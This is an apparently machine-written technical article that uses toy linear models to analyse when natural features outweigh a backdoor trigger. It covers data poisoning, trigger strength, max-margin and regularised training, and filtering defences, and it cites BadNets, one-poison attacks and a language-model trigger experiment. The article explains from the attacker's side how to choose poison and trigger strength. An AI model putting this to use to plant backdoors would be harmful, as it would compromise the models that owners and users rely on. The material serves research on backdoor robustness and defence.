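# Toy linear models of backdoor robustness: when natural features outweigh a trigger

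## Backdoors, feature directions and weighted sums

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model. The model works as its owner expects on ordinary inputs, but gives the answer the attacker chose when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Backdoors are easiest to study in classifiers, which sort inputs into classes such as "stop sign" and "speed-limit sign". Training a classifier on labelled examples adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to fit the labels as closely as possible. Anyone who can alter some of the examples can change what the model does without touching its code. Security researchers call this data poisoning. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate defences against backdoors, lists malicious training code and direct changes to the weights as two other ways to plant one.

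The simplest mathematical model of a backdoor is a weighted sum. Some natural features of the input count towards its true class, the trigger counts towards the attacker's class, and the classifier outputs the class with the larger total. The backdoor fails whenever those features together outweigh the trigger.

### A patch in the corner of an image

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, planted backdoors in classifiers simple enough to follow by hand. They took 8,000 training images from MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. At 5%, the lowest of their three poisoning rates, they picked roughly 400 images of the digits 1 to 9, painted a white 3-by-3-pixel square in the bottom-right corner of each, and changed the label to 0. They then trained the classifiers as usual. One was logistic regression,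 which scores each digit by multiplying the 784 pixel values by that digit's weights and adding up the results.

The poisoned classifier was right on 90.1% of ordinary test images, the same as a classifier trained on clean data. When Khan and Abusaqer added the white square to test images of other digits, the poisoned classifier labeled 98.6% of them as 0. These two numbers are the usual measures of a backdoor. The first, clean accuracy, is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model classifies correctly. The second, attack success rate, is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's class. An attacker wants a high attack success rate without a change in clean accuracy, so that an owner who tests the model only on ordinary data finds nothing wrong.

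The white square is a very strong trigger, though, because the software first rescales every pixel to the same spread across the training set. If a corner pixel is white in 5% of the images and black in the rest, it is more than four standard deviations above its average wherever the square appears, which is farther than most pen strokes move any pixel.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced the attack in *BadNets* (2017), out of concern for companies that pay someone else to train their models. They added mislabelled copies of some images, each with a single bright pixel in the corner, to a digit classifier's training data, and repeated this for all 90 pairs of a true digit and a false one. The error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at most 0.09% of the triggered images did not receive the attacker's label. They also poisoned a detector of American traffic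 signs, using a yellow square as the trigger. In a photograph of a real stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it note stuck on it, the detector classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

An attack success rate is hard to interpret without its baseline, which is the rate for a network trained on clean labels. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, measured this baseline on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Their cleanly trained network assigned 6.1% of triggered dogs to "cat" because it confuses the two animals. For trucks and deer the figure was 0.1%. The source class is the true class of the attacked input, and the target class is the class that the attacker wants. Dey and Islam count only images from the source class, whereas Khan and Abusaqer count every digit except 0. These two definitions of the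 success rate coincide in a model with two classes.

Poison comes in two main kinds. Mislabelled poison is source-class examples to which the attacker adds the trigger and gives the target label, as in both digit experiments. Correctly labelled poison is target-class examples that carry the trigger and keep their true label, so someone who checks the labels by eye finds no mistake. *SoK* uses the common names "dirty label" and "clean label". With either kind, anyone quoting a poison fraction needs to say what it is a fraction of. In the correctly labelled attacks of *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026), the poison is 5% of the complete CIFAR-10 training set but half of the target class, because all of it comes from that one class of ten.

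### How a weighted sum reaches a decision

A linear read-out multiplies each feature of an input by a weight and adds the products to get a score. With two classes, one score is enough. A negative score means the source class, and a positive score means the target class.

Take airplanes as the source class and automobiles as the target class, with invented numbers. Suppose the read-out uses three natural features, properties of ordinary pictures that are evidence about what they show. "Wings" has weight −1.0, "blue sky" −0.8 and "wheels" +0.5. In one picture of an airplane the features have the values 1.2, 0.5 and 0.4. The score is

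(−1.0 × 1.2) + (−0.8 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.4) = −1.2 − 0.4 + 0.2 = −1.4,

and the picture counts as an airplane. The landing gear counted slightly against the right answer, but the other two features made up for it.

The read-out now gets a fourth weight, +2, on the presence of a corner patch. A patch of strength 0.5 adds 1.0 to the score, which becomes −0.4, so the answer is still "airplane". A patch of strength 0.9 adds 1.8, which raises the score to +0.4 and changes the answer to "automobile". The answer switches at strength 0.7, where the patch adds exactly 1.4. This model has a backdoor in the sense that a strong enough patch changes its answer, but a weak patch changes only the score.

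A trigger patch can go in the same weighted sum as wings and wheels, because each term is just a weight times an amount. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that without assumptions about what ordinary data look like, nothing distinguishes a trigger from a rare natural feature. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in a large photographic training set without changing the labels. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the model towards "cat". Some triggers work without any poisoning, and with the same photographic collection, adding a tennis ball to an unrelated picture can be enough to make a model answer "tennis ball".

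### Why the last layer of a network has this form

Logistic regression on pixels is a weighted sum, whereas a deep network passes the input through many nonlinear layers before its final step. In Gu and colleagues' formulation, that step computes a score for each class by taking a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations (the numbers that layer outputs) and adding a constant, the bias. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities without changing their order. Their digit network computes ten scores from 512 activations, while the network that Dey and Islam trained on CIFAR-10 has only 64 activations at that point. When comparing two classes, only the difference between their scores matters, and that difference is also a weighted sum of the activations, plus a constant.

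A feature such as "wings" need not correspond to a single activation. It may be a direction: a fixed pattern across many activations, which grows stronger as the feature does. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) writes the activations of a layer as a sum of such patterns, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. If the list of activations is

a = x₁φ₁ + x₂φ₂ + …,

where φᵢ is the direction of feature i and xᵢ its strength, then a read-out with weight vector θ gives the score

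θ·a = x₁(θ·φ₁) + x₂(θ·φ₂) + ….

The weight on feature i is therefore θ·φᵢ, which measures how far the weight vector θ points along that feature's direction. Likewise, if a trigger shifts the activations along a unit vector v, its weight is θ·v.

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks store features as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version, in which all features are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version has counterexamples, such as language models that represent the days of the week in a circle. The theoretical results supporting it cover only the last layer, though that is where the read-out is. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) also distinguishes the claim that features are stored along directions from the claim that a weighted sum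 can read them out. A toy linear model assumes both, and experiments are needed to test whether deep networks actually add up natural features and triggers in this way.

### Margin, regularisation and spare capacity

Three ideas from learning theory recur in the analysis of backdoors. The first is the margin, which measures how safely the model classifies an example. It can be a score, as in the work of Khaddaj and colleagues, or a distance from the decision boundary, the surface where the score is zero. Dividing the score by the length of the weight vector gives the distance. For the airplane above, if the four feature directions are at right angles and have length one, the weight vector's length is √(1.0² + 0.8² + 0.5² + 2²) ≈ 2.43, so a score margin of 1.4 is a distance of about 0.58. The trigger's weight adds to the vector's length even when the picture has no trigger, so planting a backdoor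 can shorten the distance for clean inputs without changing their scores.

Training minimises a loss, a number that is large when scores disagree with labels. Regularisation adds a penalty to the loss to keep weights small. A common choice is (λ/2)‖θ‖², half the squared length of the weight vector θ times a constant λ. Larger weights increase this penalty, so a trigger weight grows only while doing so reduces the loss on the poisoned examples by more than it adds to the penalty.

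Overfitting capacity is a model's ability to fit arbitrary labels on unusual inputs without changing its behaviour on ordinary ones. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) define a version of it called "memorization capacity". It counts how many separate sets of irrelevant inputs a class of models can label in every possible way while still agreeing with the true classifier on normal data. They show that this capacity determines whether a backdoor is possible in their setting.

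### Notation for the contest

The source class has label −1 and the target class label +1. The remaining symbols are as follows.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| k | the number of natural features, with values x₁, …, x_k and weights w₁, …, w_k |
| N | the natural sum, −(w₁x₁ + … + w_kx_k): what the natural features contribute in favour of the source class |
| t | the trigger weight |
| τ | the training strength, the size of the trigger in poisoned training examples |
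| α | the test strength, the size of the trigger in the attacked input |
| p | the poison fraction, either of one class or of the whole training set |

With the bias set to zero and nothing along the trigger direction in clean inputs, a source-class input with the trigger has the score αt − N. The natural features win when

N > αt.

If t is positive, the trigger outweighs the natural sum N once its strength α exceeds N/t. This breaking strength is 0.7 in the airplane example, where N was 1.4 and t was 2. N varies between inputs, so the attack success rate is the share of source-class inputs for which N is smaller than αt. With no trigger (α = 0), this is the share for which N is negative, which is the model's ordinary error rate on that class. For example, a clean network misclassifies 6.1% of dogs as cats.

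The trigger's size needs two symbols, one for training and one for testing, because the attacker faces different limits in each. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sticker on a stop sign. The sticker's size limits the test strength, but the attacker is free to choose the training strength. The paper's image experiments use about 9,600 CIFAR-10 training pictures of airplanes and automobiles. Poisoned pictures make up 5% of the whole training set, and all of them are airplanes with a 2-by-2 patch in the top-left corner and the label "automobile". The patch covers four pixels in three colours, which gives twelve values on a scale from 0 to 1, and a strength of 0.5 adds about 0.14 to each. The test strength stays at 0.5 while the training strength varies from 0 to 1.5.

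Notation varies across the literature. Flynn and colleagues write α for the training strength and φ for the poison fraction. Their "trigger alignment" is t, and their "benign alignment" is the average natural sum over source-class inputs. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, use one strength α for both training and test and label the source class +1. They count the poison fraction π within the source class, so with two equal classes their 10% is 5% of the whole set. Manoj and Blum use t for the target label, and Khaddaj and colleagues use α for the poisoned share of the data.

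The inequality N > αt involves two separate problems, comparing its two sides at test time and determining how training sets the weights. Once the weights are fixed, simple arithmetic shows which inputs resist a trigger of a given strength, so the useful questions are how N varies between inputs and how it grows with the number of natural features. An attacker who poisons the data influences t only through training, which chooses t and w₁, …, w_k together to fit the poisoned data with the lowest combined loss and penalty. The same poison can therefore change both sides of the inequality.

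Training may also assign the trigger very little weight. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes language models fine-tuned on poisoned examples meant to make them answer in German when a trigger is present. A model trained only on poisoned examples never answered in German, although every example contained the trigger. The paper explains this with a simple regression model. When all the data are poisoned, the trigger and the task always occur together, and regularisation favours assigning weight to the task rather than the trigger.

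## The condition for natural features to win when the weights are fixed

Once training is over the weights are constants, and an attacker can change the score only through the input. The correct prediction then survives a trigger of strength α if and only if

N > αt.

A bias b in the read-out changes the condition to N > αt + b, which makes resistance harder or easier by the same amount on every input. In the calculations below, b is zero.

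### Breaking strength

If the trigger weight t is positive, doubling the natural sum N or halving t doubles the breaking strength N/t. If t is zero, the pattern has no effect at any strength. If t is negative, adding the pattern pushes the score towards the source class, so the attacker would subtract it, for example by darkening a corner rather than brightening it.

A large enough trigger can therefore defeat any weighted sum with a nonzero t. With N = 100 and t = 0.01, the breaking strength is 10,000. Any claim of robustness needs a bound on α, and physical limits often provide one. For example, a pixel cannot be brighter than white. A read-out that caps each feature's contribution could withstand a trigger of any strength, but it would no longer be a plain weighted sum.

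The breaking strength measures resistance only along the trigger's direction. An attacker who can change the input in any direction needs a smaller change. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the smallest change that brings an input to a linear boundary. This change points along the weight vector, and its length is the input's distance from the boundary. The airplane's distance is 0.58, while the patch needs a strength of 0.7. The distance is a lower limit on the breaking strength for every trigger direction of length one.

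Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues applied this calculation repeatedly to deep networks and found very short distances. The average change was about 20% of the length of the image vector for a small digit network and 0.19% for GoogLeNet, a large photograph classifier. But they computed each change for one particular image, whereas a backdoor trigger is normally a single pattern that has to work on many images. The distance to the boundary along a fixed direction can be much greater.

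### Why the same trigger works on some inputs and fails on others

The trigger weight belongs to the model, but the natural sum belongs to the input. Suppose that five natural features each have weight 1 in favour of the source class, and that each is present in a source-class input with probability 0.8, independently of the others. N is then the number of features present. A trigger contribution αt of 2.5 loses to every input with at least three features, and the probability of that is

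10(0.8³)(0.2²) + 5(0.8⁴)(0.2) + 0.8⁵ = 0.2048 + 0.4096 + 0.3277 ≈ 0.942.

A contribution of 3.5 loses only to inputs with four or five features, which removes the first term and leaves 0.737.

| Trigger contribution αt | Features needed to resist | Inputs that resist | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| 2.5 | 3 | 94.2% | 5.8% |
| 3.5 | 4 | 73.7% | 26.3% |
| 4.5 | 5 | 32.8% | 67.2% |
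| 5.5 | more than exist | 0% | 100% |

A contribution of 3.5 succeeds on more than a quarter of inputs, those with three features or fewer, although comparing it with the average of N = 4 would suggest that it fails.

Spam filters were an early practical case of the same arithmetic. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek studied filters that add up a weight for each word in an email and block the message if the total exceeds a threshold. Words typical of legitimate email have negative weights, so a spammer can append them to lower the total. Lowd and Meek rescaled the weights so that the median blocked message was 1 above the threshold. Added words with a total weight of −1 then get half of the blocked spam through, while the half with higher totals stays blocked.

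They compared two filters trained on unpoisoned data, naive Bayes and a form of logistic regression. The logistic filter let through 31% less spam, but its most negative weight was −0.63, against −0.13 for naive Bayes. One well-chosen word could therefore supply 63% of what the median message needed to pass the logistic filter.

### Noise in the natural features

Most features vary by degree rather than being simply present or absent. Let the natural sum over source-class inputs have average N̄ and standard deviation σ, and let it follow a normal distribution, so that N = N̄ + σZ with Z a standard normal variable. The attack succeeds when N̄ + σZ < αt, that is, when Z < (αt − N̄)/σ. Hence

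attack success rate = Φ((αt − N̄)/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Setting α to zero gives Φ(−N̄/σ), the ordinary error rate on the source class. The success rate reaches 50% when the trigger contribution equals the average natural sum, and 90% when it exceeds that average by 1.28σ.

The five-feature example has N̄ = 4 and σ = √(5 × 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 0.89. For trigger contributions of 2.5 and 3.5, the formula gives 4.7% and 28.8%. These are fairly close to the exact values of 5.8% and 26.3%, even with so few features.

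Clean inputs may also vary along the trigger direction. If this variation is independent of the natural features and has standard deviation s_v, it adds t²s_v² to σ². This term can be tiny. Flynn and colleagues, whose expression for trained classifiers has the same form, calculated that the trigger terms made up less than half a percent of the score's variance in their airplane and automobile data.

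### How resistance grows with the number of features

Let each of k natural features contribute m on average, with independent noise of standard deviation s. The averages add up to N̄ = km. The variances add up to ks², so the standard deviation is only s√k, and the attack success rate becomes

Φ((αt − km)/(s√k)).

Quadrupling the number of features quadruples the average natural sum but only doubles the noise. If the trigger's contribution stays a fixed multiple of the average natural sum, adding features therefore favours whichever side has the larger average. For example, when m = s, a trigger that contributes half the average natural sum succeeds on 15.9% of inputs with 4 features, 2.3% with 16, and 0.13% with 36, even though its contribution grows ninefold from 4 features to 36. With the same numbers of features, a trigger that contributes one and a half times the average natural sum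 succeeds on 84.1%, 97.7%, and 99.9% of inputs.

Natural features are rarely independent, since a picture that shows an airplane's wings usually shows its tail too. In the extreme case, the five features of the earlier example are either all present or all absent. N is then 5 on 80% of inputs and 0 on the rest, so trigger contributions of 2.5 and 3.5 both fail on 80%. This makes the model less robust than before to the weaker trigger and more robust to the stronger one. Any trigger, however small its contribution, succeeds on the other 20%, because those inputs contain no natural evidence.

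If the noise in every pair of features has correlation r, the variance of the natural sum is

σ² = ks²[1 + (k − 1)r].

The ratio of average to noise is then the same as for k/[1 + (k − 1)r] independent features, a number that never exceeds 1/r. With r = 0.25, a hundred features give the same ratio as about four independent ones. The success rates below are for a trigger contribution of 8, with m = s = 1.

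| Features k | Average natural sum | Success rate, r = 0 | Success rate, r = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 97.7% | 93.5% |
| 16 | 16 | 2.3% | 17.9% |
| 36 | 36 | below 0.001% | 6.8% |
| 100 | 100 | below 0.001% | 3.5% |

The last column approaches 2.3% and goes no lower, because the model's error rate without a trigger approaches the same value. Correlated features still raise the average natural sum, so they eventually outweigh a trigger of fixed size, but they cannot remove those errors.

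The variance formula is standard. *Integration of cortical population signals for visual perception* applies it to neurons whose signals the brain pools to make a sensory decision. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) treats the general problem. It finds that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each additional source can fall very quickly.

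### The angle between the read-out and the trigger

Predictions depend only on the direction of the weight vector, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number changes none of them. We therefore set the vector's length to one, and θ now stands for the angle by which it is turned from the natural features towards the trigger. We assume that the k natural feature directions are at right angles to one another and to the trigger, that they share their part of the weight equally, and that each feature has mean size m.

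A unit vector spread equally over k directions gives each a weight of 1/√k. If the whole read-out pointed along the natural features, the natural sum would average k × m/√k = √k·m. Turning by θ multiplies this by cos θ and gives the trigger a weight of sin θ. The average source-class input therefore resists when √k·m·cos θ > α sin θ, or

tan θ < √k·m/α.

With 25 features of mean size 1 and a trigger of strength 5, the read-out can turn by up to 45 degrees before the trigger wins. Doubling the trigger's strength lowers this limit to 26.6 degrees, while increasing the number of features to 100 at the original strength raises it to 63.4 degrees. If the inputs have independent noise of standard deviation s in every direction, the score's noise also has standard deviation s at every angle, so the attack success rate is Φ((α sin θ − √k·m·cos θ)/s).

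The angle may be undetectable from clean data. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) shows that tilting a linear classifier along a direction in which the data do not vary shrinks all the scores by the same factor and changes no classifications. Few classifications change even if the data vary slightly in that direction. In the paper's example, the variance along the tilt direction is a millionth of the variance along the original one, and a tilt from 9 to 81 degrees changes the classification of only 0.2% of inputs. This tilt raises tan θ from 0.16 to 6.3, so if the tilt direction were a trigger, its breaking strength would fall by a factor of 40 with almost no effect on clean accuracy.

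### A patch that covers natural features

So far the trigger has only added to the input, but many real triggers also hide part of it. *Lightweight Spectral Subspace Filtering for Trojan-Resilient AI Inference Engines* (Chatterjee, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) lists eight common image triggers. One replaces a 3-by-3-pixel corner with a black-and-white patch, and another mixes the whole image with random noise.

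If a patch hides features that together contributed C to the natural sum, the condition becomes

N − C > αt.

In the five-feature example, a patch that contributes 2.5 and hides nothing fails on 94.2% of inputs. If it also hides one feature, at least three of the remaining four must be present for the natural features to win, and the patch fails on 81.9% of inputs. If it hides two, all three remaining features must be present, which happens on 51.2% of inputs. A patch that hides three always wins. When j of k similar features disappear, the average natural sum falls from km to (k − j)m.

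The patch's position also matters because features contribute different amounts. The airplane's wings contributed 1.2 to a natural sum of 1.4, so a patch over the wings leaves 0.2 and lowers the breaking strength from 0.7 to 0.1. A patch over the landing gear removes evidence for "automobile" and raises the breaking strength to 0.8. The worst case for the defender is a patch that hides the j features with the largest contributions. *Gaussian Robust Classification* (2011) describes an earlier model of this kind, FDROP, in which an adversary deletes the most informative features, up to a limit.

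Aseervatham, Kerzazi and Bennani (2025), in *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks*, put stamping and blending into one formula. Inside the covered region, the new image is a fraction β of the trigger pattern plus a fraction 1 − β of the original. If the features fade in proportion, and the pattern at full opacity contributes t, the natural features win when N − βC > βt. Rearranged, this is

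β < N/(t + C).

Hiding natural evidence has the same effect as adding trigger weight. Chatterjee and colleagues blend their noise pattern over the whole image at β = 0.2, so C = N and the condition reduces to N > t/4. If they had added the pattern at the same strength without fading the image, the condition would have been N > t/5.

Replacing pixels also makes the trigger's strength depend on the picture. One of Chatterjee and colleagues' triggers sets a single central pixel to its maximum brightness. In a read-out on pixels, this changes the score by the pixel's weight times the increase in brightness, so the trigger has no effect if the pixel was already at its maximum.

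### More than two classes

With several classes, the read-out gives the class with the highest score. Let f_y be the score of the true class on the clean input and f_c the score of another class c, and let t_y and t_c be the trigger's weights in those two scores. The correct prediction survives if, for every other class c,

f_y − f_c > α(t_c − t_y).

This is the two-class condition applied to each pair of scores. The gap on the left is the natural sum for that pair, and the difference on the right is the trigger weight. The breaking strength is the smallest (f_y − f_c)/(t_c − t_y) among classes with t_c > t_y. For an attacker who can move in any direction, the corresponding rule in *DeepFool* divides each gap by the length of the difference between the two weight vectors.

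A trigger can change the model's answer without changing it to the attacker's target. Suppose that a picture of an airplane scores 3.0 for "airplane", 2.5 for "bird" and 1.0 for "automobile", the target, and that the trigger's weights for these classes are 0, 1 and 2. Above strength 0.5 the answer changes to "bird", and only above 1.5 does it change to "automobile". Between these strengths the model is wrong, but the attack fails because the attack success rate counts only answers in the target class.

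### A trigger that resembles a natural feature

The calculations have also assumed that the trigger direction is at right angles to the natural ones. If it is not, adding the trigger changes the natural features as well. Let the trigger be a unit vector with components v₁, …, v_k along the natural feature directions and a remainder v⊥ along a direction that clean inputs do not use, where the read-out has weight t⊥. The total trigger weight is

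t = w₁v₁ + … + w_kv_k + t⊥v⊥.

Poisoning may create the last term, but the others exist in a cleanly trained model. In the airplane example, suppose the sticker looks somewhat like a wheel, with 0.6 of it along "wheels", which has weight 0.5, and 0.8 along the patch direction, which has weight 2. Its total weight is 0.3 + 1.6 = 1.9, so its breaking strength is 1.4/1.9 ≈ 0.74. If the patch direction had no weight, the sticker would still have a weight of 0.3 and a breaking strength of about 4.7. In the backdoored model, a sticker that resembled wings to the same degree would have a weight of −0.6 + 1.6 = 1.0 and a breaking strength of 1.4.

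Seddik and Seddik give the trigger's success rate against a cleanly trained linear model as Φ(−S − αTρ). Here S is the natural signal, α is the trigger's strength, and T is the size of a trigger of strength 1, with S and T measured in units of noise. ρ is the cosine of the angle between the signal and the trigger after rescaling to make the noise equal in every direction. In their convention, ρ is negative when the trigger points towards the target class. With S = 1.5, the model is 93.3% accurate on clean inputs. If T = 1 and ρ = −0.5, a trigger of strength 3 then moves half of the source class to the target class without any poisoning, which Seddik and Seddik do not count as a backdoor.

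A pattern chosen without regard to the classes would rarely overlap so much with the difference between them. Flynn and colleagues point out that in p dimensions a random direction's overlap with that difference is typically of order 1/√p, which is about 0.02 for the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image. They also expect small patches to overlap little with it.

An attacker who searches for an effective pattern can do much better. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) proposes that vulnerabilities to such patterns are widespread in models trained on clean data, and calls them "natural backdoors". *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) applies the term to language models for program code, where the triggers come from misleading correlations in ordinary training data. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government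 research programme on hidden backdoors, warns that a detector may flag a clean model with natural weaknesses as poisoned.

Overlap also limits defences that shrink the trigger without changing the weights. Chatterjee and colleagues estimate the directions in which known triggers shift a network's last convolutional activations, then remove 78% of each input's component along 18 of them. In the toy model, a trigger entirely within those directions would keep 22% of its contribution, and its breaking strength would be about 4.5 times as high if the natural sum stayed the same. In a validation test on CIFAR-10 with four triggers, the attack success rate after filtering was 1.15% and clean accuracy was 94.0%. Filtering 100 directions left the success rate at 1.15%, but clean accuracy fell to 57% because the additional directions carried natural features.

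## Mislabelled poison: what maximum-margin training does to the weights

When the weights are fixed, enough natural features can outweigh any trigger of limited size. But an attacker who poisons the training data also influences the weights, which can cancel this advantage. If training fits the mislabelled poison completely, the number of natural features may not affect how strong a trigger the model can withstand.

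### A model with three kinds of training example

Suppose each of k natural features equals −1 in every source-class example and +1 in every target-class example. One more coordinate holds the trigger and is zero in clean examples. The attacker takes source-class examples, sets this coordinate to τ and changes the label to +1. Let s be the sum of the natural weights. The scores are then as follows.

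| Example | Natural features | Trigger coordinate | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, source class | all −1 | 0 | −1 | −s |
| Clean, target class | all +1 | 0 | +1 | s |
| Poisoned | all −1 | τ | +1 | τt − s |

An example's score margin is its label times its score. Maximum-margin training finds the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a score margin of at least 1. This is the same as placing the decision boundary as far as possible from the nearest example, because an example's distance from the boundary is its score margin divided by the length of the weight vector.

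The clean examples require s ≥ 1. The poisoned ones require τt − s ≥ 1, or t ≥ (1 + s)/τ. For a given s, the natural weights are shortest when they are all equal to s/k, so the squared length to minimise is

s²/k + t².

Raising s above 1 would lengthen the natural weights and also require a larger t. The solution is therefore

s = 1 and t = 2/τ.

Every source-class input has a natural sum of 1, so the breaking strength is 1/t = τ/2. A trigger as strong as the one in training gives a score of −1 + 2 = +1, so the attack succeeds. At half that strength, the score is zero. Adding a bias would not change the solution, because any nonzero bias would require a larger s for one of the clean classes.

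### Why extra natural features do not help

The number of features k affects only the individual natural weights. Each weight is 0.04 with 25 features and 0.01 with 100, but the weights sum to 1 in both cases. Adding features helped in the fixed-weight calculations because the weight per feature stayed the same. Here, nothing in training requires a sum above 1, and a larger sum would also require a larger t, because the poisoned examples have the same natural features as other source-class examples.

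The angle of the read-out leads to the same conclusion. Against a trigger of strength 5, the limit was 45 degrees with 25 natural features and 63.4 degrees with 100. Training on poison of strength 5 turns the read-out past both limits, to 63.4 degrees with 25 features and 76.0 degrees with 100 (the tangent of the angle is 2√k/τ), so the trigger wins in both cases.

This also holds when the features differ and the natural sum varies. Fitting a poisoned example with natural sum Nᵢ requires τt ≥ 1 + Nᵢ, so the trigger's contribution at strength τ exceeds the largest natural sum among the poisoned examples. A test input with the trigger at that strength can be classified correctly only if its natural sum is larger than that of every poisoned example.

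However, the trigger weight falls as τ rises. In this model, an attacker limited to a trigger strength of α at test time fails if they train with τ greater than 2α.

### Ordinary training approaches the same solution

Most classifiers learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) studied logistic regression without regularisation. They proved that if some weighted sum classifies every training example correctly, gradient descent makes the weights grow without limit, but their direction converges to that of the maximum-margin vector. This happens because the logistic loss falls exponentially at large margins, so the examples with the smallest margins eventually supply nearly all of the gradient.

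The weights converge slowly to the maximum-margin direction. For almost all datasets, the remaining difference in direction shrinks in proportion to 1/log n after n steps, so squaring the number of steps only about halves it. A network owner will usually stop training long before the weights reach the limit. Stopping early changes the exact breaking strength, but once the model classifies all the poisoned examples as the attacker wants, a trigger of strength τ already outweighs the natural features in those examples.

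According to *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025), when each step uses the whole training set, the optimiser Adam tends towards the maximum-margin solution that minimises the largest weight instead of the length of the weight vector. With one example per step, Adam can reach the solution with the shortest weight vector on some datasets. In the small model, minimising the largest weight also gives s = 1 and t = 2/τ whenever τ is less than 2k. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) studies margin maximisation in a class of nonlinear networks.

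### When training can leave the poison unfitted

A support-vector machine is a classifier that maximises the margin, usually in a "soft" form that tolerates some violations. It minimises

½(w₁² + … + w_k² + t²) + C × (sum of the hinge losses).

The hinge loss of an example is zero if its score margin is at least 1, and otherwise equals 1 minus the margin. C is the weight on the hinge loss in the training objective, so a small C means strong regularisation.

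Let q be the number of poisoned examples. Raising t by a small amount ε lowers the hinge loss of each poisoned example by at most τε, which is worth at most Cqτε in total. It also adds about tε to the penalty. Training stops raising t when the cost matches the gain, so

t ≤ Cqτ.

The small model has an exact solution. If the number of clean examples n is at least q + 1/(kC), they hold s at 1, and t is the smaller of Cqτ and 2/τ. The breaking strength is therefore the larger of 1/(Cqτ) and τ/2. For C = 0.01, τ = 5 and plenty of clean examples, this gives:

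| Poisoned examples q | Trigger weight t | Score of a poisoned example | Breaking strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | −0.75 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.10 | −0.50 | 10 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0 | 5 |
| 6 | 0.30 | +0.50 | 3.3 |
| 8 | 0.40 | +1 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 0.40 | +1 | 2.5 |

With fewer than four poisoned examples, the natural features outweigh the trigger at its training strength, because misclassifying the poisoned examples gives a lower training objective than fitting them. Beyond eight poisoned examples, adding more has no effect. In general, the natural features outweigh a trigger of strength τ when Cqτ² is less than 1.

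Many programs average the loss over the training set instead of summing it. If the penalty is λ/2 times the squared length of the weight vector, the bound becomes t ≤ pτ/λ, where p is the fraction of the training set that is poisoned.

An attacker can make up for a small q with a large τ, so even scarce poison may be dangerous. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, use the same loss and show that one poisoned example can be enough. If clean data do not vary along the trigger direction, a strength above 1/√C guarantees the backdoor. In the small model, this is also the threshold for a single poisoned example to defeat the natural features, and it equals 10 when C = 0.01. Peinemann and colleagues did not examine whether a filter for unusual training examples would catch one with such a strong trigger.

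Stronger regularisation eventually makes the number of natural features matter again. If C is below 1/(k(n − q)), even the clean examples fall short of a margin of 1. Each clean example then adds Ck to the natural sum and each poisoned example subtracts Ck, which gives s = kC(n − q), while t is still Cqτ. The breaking strength is

k(n − q)/(qτ).

This is the highest value that regularisation can achieve in the model, and it is proportional to k. With 25 features, a training strength of 5 and 50 poisoned examples out of 1,000, it is 90, compared with 2.5 when training fits all the poison. Regularisation this strong doesn't reduce clean accuracy in the small model, which has no noise, but it can on real data.

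### Experiments on regularisation

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues studied this trade-off in *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021), using support-vector machines, logistic regression and other classifiers. They trained each classifier on a pair of classes, such as the digits 7 and 1 or airplanes and frogs, with 1,500 images per pair. The digit classifiers took pixels as input, and the others took features from a pretrained network. The attack relabelled images from both classes and used a separate trigger for each class, because a linear model cannot associate one trigger with two opposite labels.

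They multiplied the loss on the poisoned examples by a factor β, raised β from 0 to 1, and measured how fast the loss on triggered test images fell. In the small model, this replaces q with βq, so the hinge loss on a triggered example is

2 − Cβqτ²

until it reaches zero. The model therefore predicts faster learning with weaker regularisation, more poison or a larger trigger. Cinà and colleagues found all three effects. They poisoned 1%, 10% or 20% of the data and, for digits, enlarged the patch from 3-by-3 to 6-by-6 pixels, which would roughly quadruple τ².

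The linear classifiers' weight vectors also grew longer as the classifiers learned the backdoor. The poisoned support-vector machine had large weights in the bottom-right corner, where the trigger was. This fits the small model, in which learning the backdoor raises the weight vector's squared length from 1/k to 1/k + 4/τ².

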